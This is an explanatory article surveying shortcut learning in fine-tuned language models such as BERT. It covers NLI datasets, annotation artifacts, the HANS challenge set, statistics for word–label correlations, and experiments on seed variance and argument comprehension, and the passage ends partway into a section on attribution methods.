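# Shortcut learning in fine-tuned language models: confident answers from surface patterns in text

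## What is shortcut learning in a fine-tuned language model?

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine learning models to pick up rules that give right answers on data like their training data but wrong answers once a surface pattern in the data changes. In text, the pattern may be a word such as "not", the length of a sentence, or the overlap in wording between two sentences. A language model can reach a high benchmark score with such a rule while doing something much simpler than the benchmark's designers intended. When the pattern misleads, the model often assigns a high probability to its wrong answer. Most of the controlled research concerns models fine-tuned for a single task.

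### From pretrained network to classifier

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, they train a neural network on a very large body of unlabelled text, for instance by hiding some words and training it to fill them in. In fine-tuning, they train that network further on examples of a particular task or behaviour. Many experiments on shortcuts follow the method described in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). The researchers took a pretrained network, also named BERT, added one output layer for the new task, and trained the result on labelled examples. Standard training, which the papers call empirical risk minimisation, adjusts the network to lower its average loss over the examples. The loss on an example is higher when the network gives the correct label a lower probability.

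The most common task in this literature is natural language inference (NLI). A model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, define the label as entailment if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is true, contradiction if the hypothesis must be false whenever the premise is true, and neutral otherwise.

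Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, give this pair as an illustration:

> Premise: The actor was encouraged by the lawyer.
> Hypothesis: The actor encouraged the lawyer.

Delete "was" and "by" from the premise and the hypothesis is what remains. Every word matches, and the words even come in the same order. But the premise has the lawyer doing the encouraging, so the hypothesis does not follow from it. (People can argue over whether the right label is neutral or contradiction. The actor might have encouraged the lawyer too, though anyone who utters the premise would normally suggest otherwise. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, sidestep the question by merging both labels into "non-entailment".)

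Swapping the two people in the premise gives "The lawyer was encouraged by the actor." The hypothesis does follow from this premise, although the two premises contain the same words. A model that answers "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise gets the swapped pair right and the original pair wrong. Anyone who tested it only on pairs like the swapped one would conclude that it understood the passive.

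BERT behaves this way after fine-tuning on NLI. McCoy and colleagues generated 1,000 passive sentence pairs in which the premise entails the hypothesis and 1,000 in which it does not. BERT's accuracy was 1.00 on the first set and 0.00 on the second. It scored about 84% on the ordinary NLI test set.

The probabilities come from the last step of the computation. The output layer produces one raw score per label, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. For scores z_1 to z_K, the probability of label k is

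p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

Suppose a model gives the actor-and-lawyer pair a score of 4 for entailment, 1 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. The exponentials of these scores are roughly 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The model answers with the most probable label, and its confidence is usually defined as that label's probability, as *Class Adaptive Network Calibration* (2022) explains. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 10 to all three changes nothing, but raising the entailment score alone from 4 to 8 lifts the confidence to 99.9%. The formula uses only the scores, regardless of how the network arrived at them, so a rule that matches words can produce a confidence of 93.6% just as well as a rule that takes account of grammar.

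### The definition

A shortcut is a decision rule that performs well on in-distribution test data but fails on out-of-distribution test data, which reveals a mismatch between the solution people intended and the one the model learned. This definition comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020), and later work on language models has adopted it.

In-distribution data come from the same source, by the same process, as the training data. Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, write this as P_train(X, Y) = P_test(X, Y), where X is the input text and Y its label. Data are out-of-distribution when the two distributions differ, for example in topic or dialect. A cue is the surface pattern a shortcut relies on, and the difference that matters for shortcuts is a change in how the cue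 correlates with the label. When a cue correlates with a label in the training data but isn't part of the task, the correlation is called spurious.

Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts by narrowing down the set of all possible rules, and the same method works for NLI. Most possible rules are useless even on the training data, such as "answer entailment if the premise contains the letter e". Some rules, like a lookup table, work only on the training pairs. A smaller set also works on new pairs from the same source. This set includes both shortcuts and the intended solution, which is to work out who did what to whom. Only the intended solution keeps working when a shortcut's cue no longer predicts the label.

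One weakness of the definition, which Geirhos and colleagues admit, is that people can disagree about which solution is intended. There is little room for dispute in the example of the actor and the lawyer, since no competent reader thinks that matching words settles who encouraged whom, but other tasks are less clear-cut. Failure out of distribution is also too loose a criterion on its own, because every model fails on some sufficiently strange input. Geirhos and colleagues therefore ask that an out-of-distribution test have a well-defined right answer, which rules out testing an image classifier on white noise. In practice, to show that a model uses a shortcut, a researcher has to name the cue and find or build examples in which it suggests the wrong answer.

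### Why a held-out test set misses it

Researchers usually evaluate a model by splitting a dataset at random, training on one part and testing on the other. Because the split is random, each cue appears with each label at about the same rate in both parts, so a rule that exploits a cue in training still helps the model on the test.

A simple inequality shows how little such a test can reveal. Take any two rules f and g. On data from a distribution P, their accuracies can differ by no more than the probability that they give different answers:

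|accuracy(f) − accuracy(g)| ≤ P(f(X) ≠ g(X))

A natural language inference (NLI) model could be perfect except that it answers "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. McCoy and colleagues counted the relevant cases in MNLI, the standard NLI training set, which has 392,702 training pairs. The word-matching rule gave the right label in 2,158 cases and the wrong one in 261, so it was right 89% of the time where it applied. If a test set of 10,000 pairs contains pairs where the rule fails at the same rate, the model will get about seven wrong and lose 0.07 of a percentage point of accuracy, too little for anyone reading a leaderboard to notice.

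The classic case of this mistake is Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to involuntary changes in the questioner's posture. Hans answered correctly 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% of the time when he could not.

Pfungst's method of removing the cue while keeping the question is still the basic way to test for a shortcut. A drop in accuracy on new data is weaker evidence of one, because the new data may simply be harder. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of distribution shifts that occur in practice, gives the example of counting wheat plants in photographs. If plants grow more densely in the regions where the test photographs come from, a model will count them less accurately there even if it trained on photographs from those regions. But general difficulty is a poor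 explanation of BERT's results on passives. If those sentences were merely hard for BERT, it should have made errors in both directions, but practically all of its errors were in one direction.

### Memorising, missing knowledge and overconfidence

People often run shortcut learning together with other failures, and the differences matter for what one would do about it.

A model that has memorised its training examples does well on them and badly on new ones from the same source, and the ordinary held-out test is designed to detect this. A model that has learned a shortcut passes that test because the shortcut generalises to new examples. BERT, for instance, had never seen the generated sentences about actors and lawyers, but it applied word matching to them very consistently. Geirhos and colleagues describe such cases as a failure to generalise in the intended direction, which seems right.

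Missing knowledge is harder to rule out. BERT may have had no representation of who does what in a passive sentence, and so relied on the words alone. McCoy and colleagues think this unlikely, because in earlier tests the same version of BERT did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires at least telling a subject from an object. Fine-tuning on MNLI, which is far smaller than the pretraining corpus, probably did not erase that ability. They conclude that BERT most likely had the information and that MNLI did not make clear how it bears on inference. The argument is indirect, since success at verb agreement does not prove that a network can parse a passive sentence. If the argument holds, the remedy lies more in the fine-tuning data than in a larger pretrained model.

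A model is overconfident if its average confidence is higher than its accuracy, which can happen without any shortcut. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that, on several image and language tasks, the confidences of the networks of the time did not match their true probability of being right. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that most of the models it examined were slightly overconfident on in-distribution data, and became more so as the data moved further from the training distribution. So when a fine-tuned model gives confident wrong answers on unusual sentences, the cause may be this general overconfidence rather than a shortcut. A model can also follow a shortcut and still give its answer a modest probability, if the cue was only moderately reliable in training.

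### Two claims and the data for testing them

The case against fine-tuned language models thus consists of two claims, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

The first claim is that the models rely on cues. If they do, adding or removing a cue without changing the correct label should change a model's answers, and accuracy should drop sharply on examples where the cue points to the wrong label. BERT's results on passives fit this prediction for one cue and one sentence form.

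The second claim is that the models are more confident than they should be when they rely on a cue. Du and colleagues, whose survey concentrates on models with fewer than a billion parameters, report that models give overconfident predictions on easy examples that a shortcut can solve. Testing this claim requires the model's probabilities as well as its accuracy. Because of the general overconfidence just described, it also requires a comparison with the same model's confidence when no misleading cue is present. Studies also define confidence differently. For a fine-tuned classifier, it is the softmax probability. Yuan and colleagues asked large chat models to state their certainty as a percentage, which is a different quantity and need not match the softmax probability.

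Five datasets supply much of the evidence on the two claims:

- MNLI, the Multi-Genre NLI corpus of Williams and colleagues, has 433,000 premise–hypothesis pairs from ten genres of English, with hypotheses that crowd workers wrote to order for each label.
- HANS, which McCoy and colleagues built from templates, has 30,000 NLI pairs, half of which make matching words or phrases give the wrong answer.
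- FEVER, from Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, has 185,445 claims that annotators derived from Wikipedia sentences, many of them by deliberate alteration, and labelled as supported, refuted or lacking enough information.
- SST-2, part of the benchmark collection that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, assembled, has 67,000 training sentences from film reviews, each positive or negative.
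- CivilComments, from Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, has nearly 2 million online comments with toxicity labels, and for 450,000 of them a record of which identity groups the comment mentions, so that researchers can check whether a classifier treats the mention itself as a sign of toxicity.

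## Which patterns in text become shortcuts, and when is a pattern fair evidence?

Almost any property of a text, even a particular author's style, can serve as a cue if it occurs more often with one label than with the others in the training data.

### Kinds of cue

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, sort cues into three classes: occurrence (whether a certain word or phrase is present), style (how the text is written) and concept (what the text is about). They divided these classes into seven types and planted each type in training data. For the single-term cue, for example, they added "honestly" to more of the Yelp reviews as the star rating rose, from none of the one-star reviews and a quarter of the two-star reviews up to all of the five-star reviews. They then fine-tuned BERT and measured its accuracy on test data with the same link between cue and label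 and on test data with the link reversed.

| Class | Cue | Planted link | Accuracy, same link | Accuracy, reversed link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occurrence | Single term | "Honestly" goes with high ratings | 63.4% | 36.4% |
| Occurrence | Synonyms | Any of 15 phrases like "frankly speaking" goes with high ratings | 63.5% | 44.8% |
| Occurrence | Category | Naming a country goes with high ratings, naming a city with low ones | 65.0% | 38.1% |
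| Style | Register | Formal language goes with high ratings, casual language with low ones | 60.8% | 41.5% |
| Style | Author | Shakespeare's style goes with high ratings, Hemingway's with low ones | 60.4% | 33.3% |
| Concept | Occurrence | Remarks on a beer's aroma go with high ratings of its palate, remarks on its appearance with low ones | 78.8% | 66.4% |
| Concept | Correlation | The opinion of the aroma matches the rating of the palate | 91.2% | 69.5% |

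The first five rows are for Yelp reviews and the last two for beer reviews, so the sizes of the drops can't be compared between the two groups. The planted links are also very strong, probably stronger than most that arise by accident. Still, the results show that BERT can pick up something as diffuse as an author's style (the language model Llama 2 did the rewriting).

Some cues that matter a lot in practice have no obvious place in this scheme. Word overlap, for instance, is a relation between two sentences. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, measured it in SNLI, an older NLI dataset whose premises are image captions. Every word also occurs in the premise in 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, but in only 0.2% of neutral and contradicting ones. Since the three labels are about equally common, answering "entailment" for every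 hypothesis with full overlap would be right about 96% of the time.

Length is a cue in SNLI too. The median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens (words or punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed hypotheses have 7 or fewer. Position can be a cue in question answering, where a model finds the answer in a passage. *Look at the First Sentence* (2020) reports that in SQuAD, a standard dataset for this task, the answer is in the first sentence for 28,263 of the 87,599 training questions. Punctuation is a convenient cue for experiments because it rarely affects the right answer. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) edited MNLI so that a quarter of the hypotheses ended in "!!" and 90% of those had the label neutral.

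### Where cues come from

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, distinguish three processes that can tie a cue to a label:

- Label-generated cues: the label comes first and influences the wording, as when someone sets out to write a contradiction and reaches for "not".
- Confounding: a hidden factor influences both. If professional critics write formally and also rate harshly, formal language will go with low ratings without being the reason for them.
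- Selection bias: the way people gather examples favours some combinations, as when a search engine returns mostly favourable reviews of famous films.

The best-documented cues in NLI arose because crowd workers wrote each hypothesis to fit an assigned label, in both SNLI and MNLI. Gururangan and colleagues looked for the words that best predict each label. For contradiction, these include "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", since negating the premise is a quick way to contradict it. They also include "sleeping", which is incompatible with nearly any activity in a caption, and "cat", probably because many captions describe dogs. For entailed hypotheses, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For neutral ones, they added a plausible detail or a purpose.

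Some of this may come from the instructions. The SNLI guidelines used two dogs running through a field as an example and gave "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed hypothesis. "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the words that most strongly indicate entailment in the dataset.

Cues like these are annotation artifacts, and a simple way to estimate their extent is to train a classifier on the hypotheses alone. The classifier can't be doing inference, because it isn't given the premise. Gururangan and colleagues did this with fastText, which works from counts of words and word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI it reached 53.9% on the genres in the training set and 52.3% on new ones, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

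The fact-checking dataset FEVER has the same problem. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT on the claims without the evidence, and it reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Some of that gain may not come from artifacts, since pretraining on Wikipedia may have given the model facts that help it identify false claims. To estimate this effect, they trained a simpler classifier twice, once with pretrained word representations, which carry some information about the world, and once with random ones. It scored 57.3% and 54.1% respectively, so most of its advantage over guessing came from the wording of the claims.

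Individual workers also have their own habits. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied MNLI and two smaller question-answering datasets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. When they added the identity of each example's writer to the input, BERT's accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, but the gain on CommonsenseQA was not statistically significant. They then tested BERT on examples from workers who had contributed nothing to the training set. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than with a random split of the same size.

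To check whether the new workers had written harder questions, Geva and colleagues took the most productive workers one at a time and moved up to 30% of each worker's examples from the test set to the training set. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on the two question-answering datasets, which inherent difficulty would not explain. It barely changed on MNLI, which has 380 workers and apparently isn't dominated by any one worker's quirks. MNLI's artifacts must come mostly from habits that many workers share, so hiring more workers of the same kind would probably not remove them.

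Replacing the workers with language models made the labels easier to predict from the hypotheses alone, at least with models from 2023. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B nearly the same instructions as the SNLI workers. BERT reached 86% to 96% accuracy using only the models' hypotheses, compared with 72% using only the human-written ones. In GPT-4's training set of 133,629 hypotheses, the phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times, usually as a contradiction. The researchers deliberately left the output unfiltered, so a curated dataset could contain fewer of these patterns.

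### Measuring the link between a word and a label

Ranking words by p(y|w), the share of a word's occurrences that come with label y, puts rare words at the top. A word that occurs once has a share of 100% for some label. Schuster and colleagues therefore rank by local mutual information (LMI), which also takes account of how common the word is:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log( p(y|w) / p(y) )

Here p(w, y) is the number of times word w occurs in texts with label y, divided by the total number of words in the dataset, and p(y) is the overall share of label y. The logarithm is zero if the word is no more common with y than chance would predict. Multiplying by p(w, y) gives more weight to words that occur often.

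Take an invented corpus of 3,000 hypotheses, 1,000 per label, each ten words long. It has 30,000 word occurrences, and p(contradiction) = 1/3. Suppose "not" occurs 300 times, 240 of them in contradictions, and "nobody" occurs 10 times, always in contradictions. With natural logarithms,

LMI(not) = (240/30,000) · ln(0.8 / 0.333) = 0.008 · 0.875 = 0.0070

LMI(nobody) = (10/30,000) · ln(1 / 0.333) = 0.00033 · 1.099 = 0.00037

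"Nobody" is the more reliable sign of a contradiction, but "not" has 19 times the local mutual information (LMI). This ranking is useful for finding shortcuts, because a rule about "nobody" would help a model with only 10 of the 3,000 examples.

LMI has the opposite weakness and can overrate very common words. If "the" occurs 2,000 times in the same corpus, 700 of them in contradictions, its share is 35%, barely above a third, but its LMI is 0.0011, three times that of "nobody". This may partly explain why Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, found function words, numbers and punctuation alongside negations at the top of their LMI rankings.

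A significance test helps distinguish a word's real association with a label from chance. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) compute z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n), where p̂ is the observed share of the word's occurrences that have the label, p₀ is the share expected by chance and n is how often the word occurs. In the invented corpus, z is 17.1 for "not", 4.5 for "nobody" and 1.6 for "the", so the skew of "the" could easily be due to chance.

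### Is every predictive word spurious?

None of these statistics can tell whether a correlation is spurious. "Awesome" will score highly for positive film reviews, as it should.

Gardner and colleagues nevertheless hold that all such correlations are spurious in a language-understanding task. They define a competency problem as one in which no single feature, such as the presence of a word, carries any information about the label. With two labels, the probability of either label given any word, p(y|w), should therefore be 0.5. They acknowledge that "amazing" does predict a positive review and that a system built to sort reviews should use this. But they attribute the correlation to how often reviewers use the word in various ways. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can be negated or used sarcastically and would not judge by the word alone, so they argue that a test of understanding should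 not reward a model for doing so.

They also show why real datasets will not meet this standard. Suppose that half of all possible reviews containing "amazing" are positive, but that the process of collecting data discards each negative one with probability r. For every positive review that stays, 1 − r negative ones stay on average, and the positive share becomes

p(positive | amazing) = 1 / (2 − r)

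At r = 0.5, the share is two thirds. Collecting more reviews in the same way doesn't change the share, but z grows with the square root of n, so a larger dataset will have more words with a detectable skew.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing a dataset until no single word predicts a label does too little. In their toy training set, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. The set is balanced because each of the four words occurs once with each label. A model can still memorise the four word pairs, and it will then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". If word pairs were balanced too, longer phrases could still predict labels, and balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text would leave nothing to learn from.

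Schwartz and Stanovsky also think that fully balancing a dataset would be undesirable. Texts leave much unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift. These assumptions are sometimes wrong, but a model without them would understand less.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, separates two properties that are often confused when people call a word "spurious". A word is informative if its presence changes the probability of the label, which is the property Gardner and colleagues object to. The label is invariant to a word if replacing the word doesn't change the label. Suppose reviewers tend to like pizza. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" are informative. Changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the review positive, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" does not. Eisenstein would focus on words like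 "pizza", which predict the label even though the label doesn't depend on them.

A word can also be relevant without being correlated with the label. In a dataset with equal numbers of "is great", "isn't great", "is disappointing" and "isn't disappointing", no single word predicts the sentiment, although changing either word in a phrase reverses it. This balance depends on negation occurring in exactly half of the positive and half of the negative sentences. Eisenstein concludes that real language will almost never meet Gardner and colleagues' standard that no single word should predict the label. Deciding which correlations are dangerous therefore requires knowledge of the task.

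Joshi and colleagues take the causal approach further with two quantities. For examples that have both the feature and the label, the probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature with something else that fits the context would change the label. For examples that have neither, the probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label.

A director's name in a film review has low necessity and low sufficiency, so a good model should ignore it. Joshi and colleagues classify "not" and word overlap as features with high necessity and low sufficiency, which a good model must use together with the rest of the text. They call a feature spurious to the extent that it is not sufficient, and concede that this definition, strictly applied, makes practically every feature of language spurious.

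### "Awesome" and "not"

The correlation of "awesome" with positive film reviews is spurious by the standard of Gardner and colleagues, as is that of a popular director's name. This seems wrong for "awesome", because the word expresses approval and the name does not. Eisenstein's distinction easily separates the word from the name.

Whether a word is necessary or sufficient for a label depends on the rest of the text. In the one-line review "The film was awesome", the word "awesome" is close to necessary. In a long rave with twenty signs of approval, replacing it changes nothing. Adding it to a negative review might make the review positive, or might produce "awesome trailer, dreadful film", which is still negative. A low average necessity is therefore not enough to show that a word is irrelevant, and it is better to ask what the word contributes in a particular text.

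With the NLI premise "A man is playing a guitar," the hypothesis "The man is not playing an instrument" is a contradiction, and deleting "not" makes it an entailment. But "The man is famous" and "The man is not famous" are both neutral. If adding "not" typically turns entailed hypotheses into contradictions and leaves neutral ones neutral, its sufficiency is about one half when the two kinds are equally common, so the word is relevant to the label but far from enough to determine it.

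Joshi and colleagues point out that "not" also has two separate links with contradiction. One comes from its meaning and the other from the crowd workers' habit of negating premises. Eisenstein's criteria can't distinguish these two links. Both criteria treat "isn't" and "great" alike, and Eisenstein acknowledges that singling out negation as the suspicious word needs further justification.

Much of this dispute comes from a difference in purpose. Gardner and colleagues ask how to design a test that only a model with understanding can pass, and their standard is a sensible ideal for that. Eisenstein, like Joshi and colleagues, asks what a model should do with a word, and a statistic about the word alone can't answer that question. The word "not" becomes a problem when a model predicts contradiction from it without considering the premise.

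### A working criterion

A model uses a cue as a shortcut when its answer follows the cue even in cases where the correct label does not.

If a cue should be irrelevant, such as a director's name or "!!", a researcher can change only that cue. The correct label stays the same, so the model's answer should too.

If a cue carries meaning, as "not" and "awesome" do, a researcher testing for a shortcut has to keep the cue and change the text around it so that the correct label changes. A model fails this test if it labels "awesome trailer, dreadful film" positive because of the word "awesome", although the same word is fair evidence for a positive label in "The film was awesome".

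The check for meaningful cues is harder to interpret, because a new context can add other difficulties. Joshi and colleagues compared BERT's accuracy on two sets of non-entailment pairs with high word overlap. BERT got 12.9% right on the template-built pairs in HANS, but 82.5% on pairs from MNLI. HANS contains constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", so unfamiliar grammar may explain part of the failure. The overlap was also less complete in the MNLI pairs, where the premise contained more than 80% of the hypothesis's words, rather than all of them as in HANS.

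Another possible criterion is stability. The method that Grunenwald and colleagues study keeps the relationships that hold across several sources of data and discards those that vary. This is useful because nobody has to name the cue in advance. But a relationship can be stable and still lie outside the task. Proebsting and Poliak found that a hypothesis-only BERT trained on the human-written SNLI data scored 88% on the GPT-4 version, higher than its 72% on SNLI itself. The cues it learned evidently carried over, though using them doesn't involve inferring anything from the premise.

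Conversely, a correlation can be useful without being causal. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night. Neither causes the other, but the link is reliable because both depend on the phase of the moon. A cue's stability is therefore better evidence of how risky it is to rely on than of whether it belongs to the task.

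Someone still has to decide what the correct label depends on, which can be difficult even when the data are sound. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling introduces. Beers that smell good may well tend to feel good in the mouth. If so, the aroma cue of Zhou and colleagues would predict palate ratings even in a fair sample. But it would still give the wrong answer for a fragrant, flat beer, which a model meant to rate the palate from a description of the palate should get right.

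Whether a pattern is a shortcut depends on the model's behaviour, so finding a cue in a dataset is only grounds for suspicion. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) illustrate this in *UNMASK* with the word "never" in MNLI. The odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word is present, but that correlation alone doesn't show whether a BERT model trained on MNLI relies on it. They also found correlated patterns in sentiment data, but their causal tests identified none that the models exploited.

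## How do fine-tuning experiments show that a model relies on a shortcut?

Researchers have four main ways to find out whether a fine-tuned model relies on a cue. They can test it on examples where the cue points to the wrong label, measure which words influence its answers most, plant an artificial cue in its training data, or remove the cue from a text and see whether the answer changes. The last two give the strongest evidence that the cue affects the model's answers, because the researcher changes the cue and observes the effect.

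### HANS and its three shortcuts

A challenge set consists of test examples built so that a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. HANS, which contains the passive sentences discussed earlier, tests for three shortcuts in NLI:

- Lexical overlap: the premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. This fails for "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors".
- Subsequence: the premise entails any unbroken string of its words. This fails for "The senator near the lawyer danced" and "The lawyer danced".
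- Constituent: the premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it, such as a clause. This fails for "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" and "The actor slept".

For each shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that stay plausible when the subject and object are swapped, so a model can't rule out a sentence for being implausible, as it could with "the book read the student." They used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in the constructions the templates require.

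BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, was right on 95% to 99% of the pairs where the shortcuts work. Where they fail, it was right on 16% of the lexical overlap pairs, 4% of the subsequence pairs and 16% of the constituent pairs. BERT answered "entailment" nearly every time. Its average over all six groups was 55%, close to the 50% expected by chance, but a model that guessed would have done about equally badly on both halves of the dataset.

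The difficulty of the sentences doesn't explain this pattern, because people did about equally well on both kinds of pair. Crowd workers found HANS harder than ordinary MNLI pairs and got 76% right overall, with 75% on the entailed pairs and 77% on the others. These scores are for the 95 workers who passed some simple control questions; McCoy and colleagues discarded another 105 who didn't. Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS.

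One older model receives no information about word order, so it can't tell "The doctors visited the lawyer" from "The lawyer visited the doctors". It was right on 1% to 3% of the pairs where the shortcuts fail. BERT did somewhat better, so it must take some account of word order, but its successes were very uneven. It was right on 39% of pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but on 0% when the hypothesis swapped the subject and the object. It rejected about half of the hypotheses that restate an "if" clause and almost none of those that restate the accompanying main clause.

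HANS also doesn't test BERT on equally odd sentences without word overlap, because every hypothesis consists entirely of words from its premise. A model that answered "entailment" to any short sentence about actors and lawyers would get the same scores. BERT's 84% on MNLI shows that it doesn't always answer "entailment", but MNLI sentences differ from HANS sentences in many ways besides word overlap.

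BERT can learn to classify HANS examples correctly. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to its training data, it scored practically 100% on new ones. They then repeated the experiment, leaving entailed passives out of the added data but keeping non-entailed ones. BERT got every entailed passive wrong, probably because it had learned that a passive premise means "non-entailment". A good score on a challenge set after training on similar examples may therefore reflect a new shortcut.

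### The same training, a hundred times

The HANS figures above come from a single fine-tuned BERT. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI to see how much the results vary. The copies started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the random initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

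The copies performed almost identically on MNLI. Their accuracies fell between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the test pairs on average. On the lexical overlap pairs where the shortcut fails, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. For swapped subjects and objects it ranged from 0% to 66%, so the original experiment's 0% was partly due to chance. Every copy scored between 0% and 4% on passives.

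Ravuru and Srivastava reran HANS in 2026 with three random seeds each for BERT and RoBERTa, a model of the same type with improved pretraining. The table gives the percent accuracy on the pairs where each shortcut fails.

| Shortcut | BERT, original run | BERT, 100 runs: mean (range) | BERT, 2026: mean of 3 | RoBERTa, 2026: mean of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexical overlap | 16 | 28 (5–55) | 9.5 | 80.5 |
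| Subsequence | 4 | 5 (1–14) | 1.4 | 30.2 |
| Constituent | 16 | 13 (3–24) | 5.3 | 40.7 |

RoBERTa's lead on lexical overlap is far larger than the variation between runs, so it is surely real. RoBERTa still did worse than chance on the other two shortcuts.

Smaller differences are much harder to interpret. The standard deviation of the lexical overlap score across the 100 runs was 12 points, so the difference between two BERT models fine-tuned the same way has a standard deviation of √2 × 12, or about 17 points. A new training method that beats standard training by 15 points in one run of each may therefore have no effect. Averaging over n runs reduces the standard deviation of each mean to 12/√n, which is 6 points for four runs and 3 points for sixteen.

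McCoy, Min and Linzen suspect that the training loss has many minima that BERT is equally likely to reach, so small chance differences determine where a run ends up. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) supports this. It reports that the copies that did relatively well on lexical overlap and the copies that failed lie in separate basins, or regions of parameter settings with low loss. An MNLI score doesn't show which basin a model is in. "BERT relies on lexical overlap" therefore describes a tendency across runs, and the claim is much more reliable for passives than for swapped subjects and objects.

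### A test set in which the cues cancel out

Researchers can also look for shortcuts without naming each one, by arranging the test set so that no cue of a certain kind can help. Niven and Kao (2019) did this for a task about everyday arguments in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*. Each item has a claim, a reason and two candidate warrants, which are background assumptions that connect the reason to a conclusion. In one item, the claim is that Google isn't a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that nobody has to use it. The first warrant is that other search engines don't redirect users to Google, and the second is that they all do.

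The model has to pick the warrant that makes the reason support the claim, which here is the first one. The other warrant always makes the reason support the opposite claim.

BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below the average for untrained people. Niven and Kao found this suspicious, and noticed that the warrants in items that were easy for BERT often contained telltale words, especially "not". In 64% of the items, exactly one warrant contains "not", and that warrant is correct 61% of the time. Choosing it whenever possible and guessing otherwise gives an accuracy of 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5, or 57%. In the test set, the warrant with "not" is correct only 52% of the time. If BERT was relying on cues, it must have combined many of them, and Niven and Kao found others, including "is", "do" and "cannot".

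Niven and Kao then fine-tuned BERT on the warrants alone. Nobody can do the task properly without the claim and the reason, but BERT's best run still reached 71%. Adding the reason raised the best score by four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two. They added these gains to the 71% and concluded that cues account for the whole 77%.

That sum isn't very convincing, because it uses the best of 20 runs in each condition. The median score fell from 67.5% on the warrants alone to 57.4% with the reason added, so the sum doesn't hold for a typical run.

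The balanced test set is better evidence. For every item, Niven and Kao added a copy with the claim negated. Because of how the warrants were written, the correct answer in the copy is the other warrant. A model that looks only at the warrants will choose the same one in both versions, so it will be right exactly once and score exactly 50%. BERT's mean score was 50.4% and its best was 53.3%. (Niven and Kao describe the training data as the original, unbalanced set, although one of their table captions calls it balanced.)

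They conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". This is probably close to the truth for the models they trained, but a model that understood the original arguments and overlooked the negation in the new claims would also score near 50% overall, by getting the originals right and the copies wrong. The 71% from warrants alone makes reliance on cues much more likely. We also can't infer much from the result about what BERT could learn from better data, since the training set had only 1,210 items and the cues helped predict their answers.

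### Which words influence the answer?

Attribution methods score each word in the input for its influence on the model's output. Unlike challenge sets, they work on ordinary examples and don't require researchers to guess the shortcut in advance.

Du and colleagues, in the 2021 paper that ranked words by local mutual information (LMI), used a method called integrated gradients. A gradient measures how much the output would change if one number in the input changed very slightly. The method works as follows:

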